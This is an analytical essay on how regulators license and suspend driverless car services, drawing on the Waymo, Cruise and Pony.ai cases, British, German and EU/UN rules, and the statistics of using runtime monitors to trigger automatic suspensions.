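Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the Assembly's paper, but all of them came before it opened freeway rides to the public. Millions of miles on city streets are little help in estimating how often a car will drive into a closed freeway lane. The three cars on US 101 also illustrate how cars with the same software are likely to repeat a mistake, whereas if one person misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly.

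The rule that the car must never be inside a closed section of road would be simple to write as a formula, but it is difficult to establish which sections are closed. If the perception software didn't recognise the closure, a monitor using the same data would have recorded no violation, as with the missed speed limit sign at the road works. If the software did recognise the closure and the planner still sent the car in, even a simple monitor could have stopped it. Waymo's data should show which of these happened, but the public accounts do not.

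An outside source of data would help in either case. California's rules already let emergency officials send a company the boundaries of an area in machine-readable form, and within two minutes the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. A monitor could check compliance from the car's position alone. Road authorities could publish planned closures in the same form, though this wouldn't have helped with the traffic break, which moved along the road with the patrol cars.

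The DMV could also have asked for stronger evidence before the July return. If the cars had entered none of 3,000 varied and representative closures, the rule of about 3 in *n* would have supported a claim that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. Simulation could supply most of these cases if the tests included the cameras and perception software. The condition in the November order allows the department to ask for such evidence but sets no number.

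### Cruise and Pony.ai

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost its permission in 2023 partly because of what it told the authorities. That August, its cars blocked emergency vehicles, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could not yet impose a partial restriction, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

On 2 October, a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October (the Assembly's paper uses both "revoked" and "suspended"). The department held that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented the crash, allegedly by pausing a video before the part that showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a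 driver, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi business.

Another driver caused the original collision, so a scheme that only assigned blame for crashes, as RSS does, might have cleared Cruise of it. The dragging was a separate failure. The car needed to recognise that a person was underneath it and stay still. This is so obvious to human drivers that no traffic code spells it out, and Fisher and colleagues had warned about such unwritten requirements.

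The licensing authority also has to trust the company's data. If it sees only the part of a recording that the company chooses to show, even a perfect formula can lead to the wrong verdict. The 2026 rules require every deployed car to store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. Read literally, that minimum would not have covered the dragging, which happened after the impact. It also would not cover Waymo's incursions on US 101, which involved no collision, though the DMV can request data about those separately.

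Pony.ai, a Chinese-American developer, lost its driverless-testing permit after one of its cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Nobody was hurt. According to the Assembly's paper, federal investigators traced the crash to tiny rounding errors in the software. A diagnostic check wrongly flagged a harmless discrepancy as an error in the car's position and shut down the ADS. The system had no adequate fail-safe manoeuvre for this false alarm, and the car crashed within two and a half seconds.

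Pony.ai corrected the code, and the recall affected only three vehicles. In 2022 the company lost permission to test because it had used test drivers with safety violations on their driving records. It regained permission at the end of that year, but only to test with a safety driver.

The three companies lost permission for different reasons: repeated behaviour on one type of road, a serious crash followed by a dispute over evidence, and a software fault followed by poor supervision of staff. A monitor for traffic rules might have helped with the first but would have done little about the other two.

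### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport can authorise a vehicle only if satisfied that it can drive itself safely and legally without a person watching the road. A vehicle drives "legally" under the Act if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This standard is more realistic than requiring the vehicle to obey every rule, and it suits statistical evidence, but somebody has to decide what rate of infractions is acceptable.

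A statement of safety principles will guide that decision. In writing it, the government must aim for authorised vehicles to meet the careful-and-competent standard and make British roads safer overall. The Act doesn't require a formal specification or a proof, but regulations and guidance could call for either, since the Act leaves most of the detail about evidence to them.

Each authorised vehicle must have a company that is responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle commits an infraction or stops meeting the test, the government can require the company to fix the problem, fine it, or change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The government must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform in use. Giving false safety information or withholding safety information is a crime, and the offence is more serious if somebody dies or is seriously injured. This offence addresses the kind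 of conduct alleged against Cruise more directly than the loss of a permit does.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of this depends on further regulations. In June 2025, the government announced that it would put the full system into operation in the second half of 2027. It also said it would allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026, under a separate type of permit.

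### Germany

Germany has had a law for driverless vehicles on public roads since July 2021, and detailed rules since 2022. A vehicle needs an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, and the responsible authority in the state where it will drive must approve the area. Each authority can withdraw its approval if the conditions for it no longer hold. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle can follow traffic law by itself, using technical documents and tests, but it doesn't have to provide a formal specification or a proof.

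The law also gives a definite answer for the broken-down van. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must bring itself to a safe state. It then suggests a manoeuvre to a human technical supervisor, who can work remotely and decides whether to approve it. Halder and colleagues recommended much the same for planned violations in their ranking of rules. California's exception is harder to apply to the van, because crossing a solid line to pass it mainly helps the car make progress and may not make anyone safer.

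This arrangement leaves the hardest judgements to a person, which causes delay. It also requires the vehicle to recognise when its plan would break a rule. A machine-readable version of the traffic code would be very useful for this, but the law doesn't require one.

### European and United Nations approval

In the European Union, a national authority can approve a type of vehicle for the whole market, but each country decides where driverless services may run. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has covered the driving systems of fully automated vehicles since 2022, initially for small production runs. The manufacturer must show that the system follows the traffic rules of the countries where it will operate. The authority examines the safety documents, audits how the company manages safety, and has the vehicle tested on a track and on the road. Simulation results count if the manufacturer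 shows they are credible. Authorities can restrict or withdraw vehicles that break the requirements or pose a serious risk.

The closest thing to a formal specification in any of these systems is in United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, which has been in force since January 2021. One of its original requirements concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in. If its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, as the other vehicle enters the lane, is more than

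*v/(2 × 6) + 0.35* seconds,

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first part allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allow for the delay before the brakes take effect. If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres. This has all the ingredients of an STL formula: measured quantities, a duration, a trigger and a required result. Authorities check it with tests, however, and the regulation doesn't ask manufacturers to prove that the software satisfies it in every case.

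In January 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles approved a draft of a broader regulation, which would cover automated driving systems in general, and sent it forward for a vote in June. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the company, tests, and reports from vehicles in use. National authorities would still grant approval. UN regulations usually take at least six months to enter into force after adoption, as Regulation 157 did, so adoption in June would have brought this one into force around the beginning of 2027 at the earliest.

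## Could a monitor's verdict suspend the permission by itself?

In all the systems described so far, an official decides whether to restrict a driverless service. A runtime monitor could automate part of that decision. If it recorded certain violations, the permission would lapse at once, before anyone had read a report. Reddy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no comprehensive proposal for monitoring whether driverless cars obey road rules, or for imposing a reasonable penalty when they don't.

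An automatic rule would have to specify what counts as a violation, who keeps the record, what the suspension covers, how long it lasts and what ends it. Such a rule looks workable for a short restriction on one type of road, but not for suspending a whole fleet's permission, partly for statistical reasons.

### Penalty points for a fleet

Human drivers already face a nearly automatic suspension rule. Each offence carries points, and a driver who collects too many loses the licence for a time. According to Kong (2026), in *Road safety*, Singapore will ban drivers who reach 18 points in two years from 2027, down from 24 for a first suspension. The bans will also be longer.

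These limits suit people because one licence covers one driver and because, as Reddy and colleagues note, the authorities check on licensed drivers only sporadically. A monitored fleet differs in both respects. If a very good driver commits one violation in 50,000 trips, a person who makes 1,000 trips a year would commit one every 50 years. A fleet that drives equally well but makes 500,000 trips a week would commit ten a week. At one point per violation, it would reach California's four-point limit in about three days.

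A ban is also supposed to change how people drive. Drivers and experts in CNA's *Suspensions more 'painful' than fines* (2026) thought it can, though perhaps not with habitual risk-takers. A ban may make a company's managers more careful, but unchanged software will have the same faults after six months. It makes more sense for the suspension to last until the company has fixed the fault and shown that the fix works.

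The scope of the suspension should depend on the cause. A misaligned camera is a reason to stop one car, while a fault in the planner affects every car with that version of the software. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that in November Waymo paused its freeway rides outside California too, to "evaluate our performance".

Several manufacturers may also buy the same ADS. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Balcombe and colleagues, 2022), a report by the research company TRL for Britain's Department for Transport, suggests that the regulator should be able to sanction all of them if the system has a safety-critical flaw. It also warns that a company could set up a separate manufacturer for each deployment to limit its exposure to sanctions. Under a points system, each new manufacturer would start with a clean record, and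 so would each software update if the points belonged to the version. The record should therefore follow the developer, even when a suspension covers only one version.

### What would count, and who would know?

The definition of a violation in Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* suits a monitor fairly well. A vehicle commits a traffic infraction if, while its self-driving feature is engaged, it does something that would be an offence if a person were in control, or that would make somebody liable to a penalty charge. The authority must assume that nothing can be proved about that hypothetical person's mental state, so nobody has to work out what the software "intended".

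The definition of an infraction is also very broad, and a parking ticket could count. The UK government's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework* gives two other examples: stopping on a pedestrian crossing and carrying a passenger under 14 without a seat belt. Under the Act, one infraction is enough for the government to act against an authorisation without the company's agreement. Waymo collected about 11 parking tickets a day in San Francisco in 2025. If every infraction triggered a suspension, a fleet with that record would be off the road within a day.

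Such a wide power makes sense only if somebody decides when to use it. The government says it would consider how severe the infraction was, what caused it, whether it had happened before and whether the company had previously broken the requirements. The cause can matter a great deal. Fisher and colleagues, for example, compare a car that is mistaken about the speed limit with one that speeds to avoid a crash. An automatic rule would need a much shorter list of violations, such as passing a red light or entering a closed lane, each defined by a clear formula. The list would have to exclude duties with flexible terms, such as driving with reasonable care.

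The same document asks the public how a company might determine that its car has committed an infraction, so the government had not settled that question either.

In Perren and colleagues' framework, the manufacturer and the operator detect unsafe events, investigate them and report to the regulator. They would report collisions known to the police immediately and most other data periodically, perhaps every six months. (The framework is for shuttles that travel at up to 20 mph, but is meant to extend to other vehicles.) This arrangement wouldn't work for automatic suspension, because a company could delay its own suspension by investigating slowly. The monitor would have to send its verdicts and the supporting data directly to the authority. The authority could then compare them with police reports, roadside cameras and complaints from the public, which the government lists as possible sources.

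### Five alarms in six

Even a good monitor makes mistakes, and its mistakes can easily outnumber the real violations when nearly every trip is faultless. Suppose that the monitor raises one false alarm in 10,000 trips and that it detects every real violation. The rates are invented, but they illustrate the problem:

| | Rate | Number in 500,000 weekly trips |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1 in 10,000 trips | 50 |
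| Real violations | 1 in 50,000 trips | 10 |
| All alarms | | 60 |

Five in six alarms are false, even though 99.99% of trips produce no false alarm. If a single alarm suspended the fleet, the first suspension would come within about three hours on average, and a false alarm would probably be the cause.

Safer driving raises the proportion of alarms that are false. If the cars improved until they committed only one violation a week, 50 alarms in 51 would be false. To make nine alarms in ten real at the original violation rate, engineers would have to reduce false alarms to about one in 450,000 trips. Checking each alarm again would probably be easier. If reviewers with access to other data could reject 95% of the false alarms and keep all the real ones, they would confirm ten real violations and two or three false alarms a week.

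### A limit for the whole fleet

Instead of reacting to single alarms, the authority could count confirmed violations. Suppose it tolerates an average of ten a week. A fleet that drives exactly to this standard will have more than ten in some weeks and fewer in others. If the violations are independent, the chance of exactly *k* in a week is

*e⁻¹⁰ · 10ᵏ / k!*,

which statisticians call a Poisson distribution. Adding up these chances for 18 and above gives about 1.4%, so a limit of 18 looks safe.

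But the authority would apply the limit every week. The chance that an acceptable fleet reaches 18 at least once in a year is 1 − 0.9857⁵², or about 53%. The rule would therefore be more likely than not to suspend it wrongly within a year. A limit of 22 reduces that risk to about 4%, but it is slower to detect a fleet that has become worse:

| Average number of real violations a week | Chance of reaching 18 in a week | Chance of reaching 22 in a week |
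|---|---|---|
| 10 (tolerated) | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 15 | 25% | 5% |
| 20 | 70% | 36% |
| 30 | 99% | 95% |

If violations doubled, the higher limit would take almost three weeks on average to trigger a suspension. Somebody has to decide how many wrongful suspensions to accept in return for a faster response, because the statistics don't determine that number.

Skipping the confirmation step makes the limit harder to choose. With 50 false alarms a week in the count, the limit would have to be about 78 to keep the weekly risk of a wrongful suspension near 1.4%. If real violations doubled, the count would then reach the limit in 18% of weeks, instead of 70% with confirmation.

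The assumption that violations are independent is also doubtful, because cars with the same software can repeat a mistake, as the three Waymo cars did at the freeway closure. If violations always came in threes, a fleet that averaged ten a week would reach 18 in 12% of weeks. The authority could reduce this problem by counting several violations at one place as a single incident.

The limit must depend on the number of trips, or companies would be more likely to exceed it simply because they grew. But a newcomer that makes 5,000 trips a week needs almost two years to make as many as the large fleet makes in one week. In the meantime, a limit on counts would provide very little information about the newcomer's cars, even though new services may need the closest supervision.

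Some events, such as dragging a pedestrian, are bad enough that a single one should trigger a response. Perren and colleagues nevertheless argue against tying the sanction to severity, for instance by suspending an authorisation after every preventable fatal collision. They prefer the approach of Britain's workplace safety regulator, which considers how likely an event is to happen again and how much harm it could do next time. By this standard, a near miss in a closed lane could call for a stronger response than a serious crash whose cause is unlikely to recur. That seems right for the final sanction. But finding out whether an event is likely to recur takes an investigation, and severity alone can justify a short suspension during it.

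### What automatic suspension would gain

The main advantage of automatic suspension is speed. California's order took effect six days after the three Waymo cars entered the closure, and in the meantime another car tried to pass the highway patrol's traffic break. A rule that barred the cars from freeways after the third entry could have kept them away from the traffic break. But a monitor would have had to recognise the closure, which the cars themselves may not have done.

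A fixed rule would also treat companies equally. Officials might hesitate to suspend a large service that many people use every day, and act sooner against a small one. With a published limit, anyone could check whether the authority had applied it.

Finally, the authority would rely less on the company's account of what happened. Relying on that account was the problem with Cruise. The gain is limited, though, as long as the monitor gets its data from the company's own sensors and perception software.

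### What could go wrong

Before suspending an authorisation, the British government must normally give notice, explain its reasons and consider the company's response. In urgent cases, the Act allows it to suspend first and consider the response afterwards, as soon as reasonably practicable. The government can also suspend on suspicion alone if it proposes to investigate whether an infraction occurred. A monitor's alarm could give grounds for suspicion, but the Act's wording still seems to require someone to form that suspicion and to judge whether the case is urgent.

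A company can appeal a suspension to a tribunal. If the government suspended the authorisation because of an infraction, the company can argue that the infraction never happened. If the government acted on suspicion, the company can argue only that the decision was unreasonable or that the government made a procedural error. This restriction would be hard to defend if a monitor's alarm suspended the authorisation automatically, because most unconfirmed alarms may be false and the company's best argument would be about the facts.

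A rule that lets alarms stop the fleet gives engineers a reason to make the monitor less sensitive. Even without manipulation, the rule would favour poor perception, because a car that fails to recognise a closed lane records no violation when it drives in. The British definition covers only what happens while the self-driving feature is engaged, so software that switched itself off just before a violation might escape it.

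Companies might also become less open, because an automatic rule that gave no credit for voluntary reporting would give them less reason to report problems. Perren and colleagues list immediate, voluntary reporting among the factors that could reduce a sanction, and the government wants companies to develop a "learning culture". The authority could limit these effects by setting the formulas itself, staging known violations to see how many the monitor detects, and treating a missing record as a violation.

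At 500,000 trips a week and 20 minutes a trip, an average of about 1,000 cars are carrying passengers at any moment. If they all stopped where they were, they would strand those passengers and block roads. Even a few stationary cars can be dangerous. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes as many as five Waymo cars blocking police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting in Austin. In California, a driver said that two Waymos had boxed her in for nearly 50 minutes.

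A suspension should therefore normally let the cars finish their trips but stop them from accepting new ones. The Act permits this, because a notice can take effect at a later time. The delay also matters to people who own a self-driving car, because while its authorisation is suspended, the person in the driver's seat loses the Act's protection from liability for how the car drives, and may not know it. The Act obliges the government to set requirements that make such unknowing use less likely.

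The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, cites research by Waymo that found an 85% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. If Waymo's cars are that much safer, a wrongful suspension puts passengers at greater risk by sending them back to human-driven cars. But a service that is safe on average can still have a dangerous part, and the authority would do better to suspend only that part.

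### Permission that changes with the evidence

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose this kind of piecemeal certification in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*. The authority approves pairs of a use and a context, and revises the list as evidence comes in. For a driverless taxi, one pair might be carrying passengers on freeways without road works. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this with the approval of medicines in the United States, where regulators first allow limited uses under careful oversight and then gradually allow broader ones.

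They divide testing into three stages. Early tests take place in a laboratory or another highly controlled setting. Engineers then put the system into difficult real situations, under close control, to find out where it fails. The last stage is monitored service within the approved contexts. A system can move back to an earlier stage if the evidence requires it.

Their example is a delivery drone that lands wherever it is if it loses its radio connection, and so might land on a delivery robot. The specification, written in temporal logic, requires that no such crash happen until the drone has delivered its package. Two unknown probabilities determine the risk, *p₁* for losing the connection and *p₂* for regaining it. Bakirtzis and colleagues first assume that they are equal and calculate that the drone succeeds at least about 93% of the time. If tests later show that the probabilities differ,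 the designers recalculate. The certificate might then require *p₁* to be at most 0.15. The drone might meet this condition in the suburbs but not in a city, where buildings weaken the signal, unless somebody improves its radio or adds signal towers.

A monitor could estimate *p₁* in service. A certificate could therefore list its conditions and stop applying wherever one fails, as an ODD already does when it excludes fog. The braking proof described earlier, for instance, assumes a certain maximum deceleration. If the car detects that a wet road allows only 4 m/s² instead of 8, the certificate could automatically require a lower top speed. Nobody would be accusing the company of anything, so the objection about due process largely disappears.

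Bakirtzis and colleagues acknowledge that formal methods do not show how to translate values and acceptable risk into a model. Their drone moves on a simple grid, and they did not take a real system through approval. Laws would also have to recognise the stages.

The survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes dynamic certification as a process that "terminates yet starts again" because the surroundings keep changing. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024) emphasises increasing autonomy and scope gradually as evidence accumulates. Waymo's access to Californian freeways has roughly followed this pattern, opening and closing twice, but without a published standard of evidence for the reopening.

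### Narrow the permission first, then review it

An automatic rule could impose only temporary restrictions. For example, if two independent sources confirmed three entries into closed lanes within a week, the fleet would have to avoid freeways for seven days. An official would review the evidence during that time, and the restriction would end unless the official extended it.

Most of the legal powers for such restrictions already exist, but a human must decide to use them. The California DMV has had them since April, and the British government can temporarily change the locations and circumstances that an authorisation covers. A mistaken restriction does much less harm than a mistaken suspension of the fleet, because passengers can still travel on ordinary streets. The cars must leave the freeway at an exit instead of stopping on it.

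A graded scheme might look like this:

| What the record contains | Automatic response | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| One unconfirmed alarm | The car stores the data | Whether the alarm was real |
| More confirmed violations than the fleet's limit | The authority opens an inquiry and allows no extension of the ODD | Whether the software is at fault |
| Repeated serious violations on one type of road | The cars avoid that type of road for a week | Whether to lift, change or extend the restriction |
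| A crash that injures someone | That car leaves service once it can do so safely | Whether to suspend the software version or the fleet |

Officials, who can take account of circumstances, would still decide on fines and permanent withdrawal. The British government intends to start with advice and warnings where it can. Perren and colleagues also suggest enforcement undertakings, in which the company offers a binding remedy and the regulator accepts it. British environmental regulators already use these extensively.

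### A new test after each update

Developers usually fix a software fault with an update, which also makes earlier evidence less reliable. One solution is to attach the permission to a software version and examine each new one. This need not take long in simulation, where 1,000 computers can run 3,000 one-minute scenarios in about three minutes.

The authority would have to count the failures of earlier versions, as it would for retakes by an unchanged car, because each new version gives the company another chance to pass by luck.

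Evidence from the road takes much longer to collect. Suppose the company installs the update in 5% of the fleet, and those cars make 25,000 trips a week. By the rule of about 3 in *n*, showing that the rate is below one in 50,000 would take 150,000 trips without a violation, or six weeks. If the update corrects a dangerous fault, the rest of the fleet would spend those six weeks either driving with the fault or off the affected roads.

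The examination should therefore depend on the change. For an urgent correction, the authority could test scenarios involving the fault and a random sample of others, then allow the update within a day or so. The random sample is necessary because retraining a neural network to recognise road works can also change how it responds to other things. A new planner would need the full examination and a gradual release.

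Britain has the beginnings of a suitable test. According to the government's 2026 consultation, DVSA and the Vehicle Certification Agency have adapted the examiners' assessment framework into a set of behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. They intend to use these competencies first for pilot services, and the government expects them to support authorisation later. If the authority also used them for retests, a company could regain a suspended permission by showing that its cars can now do what they had failed to do on the road.
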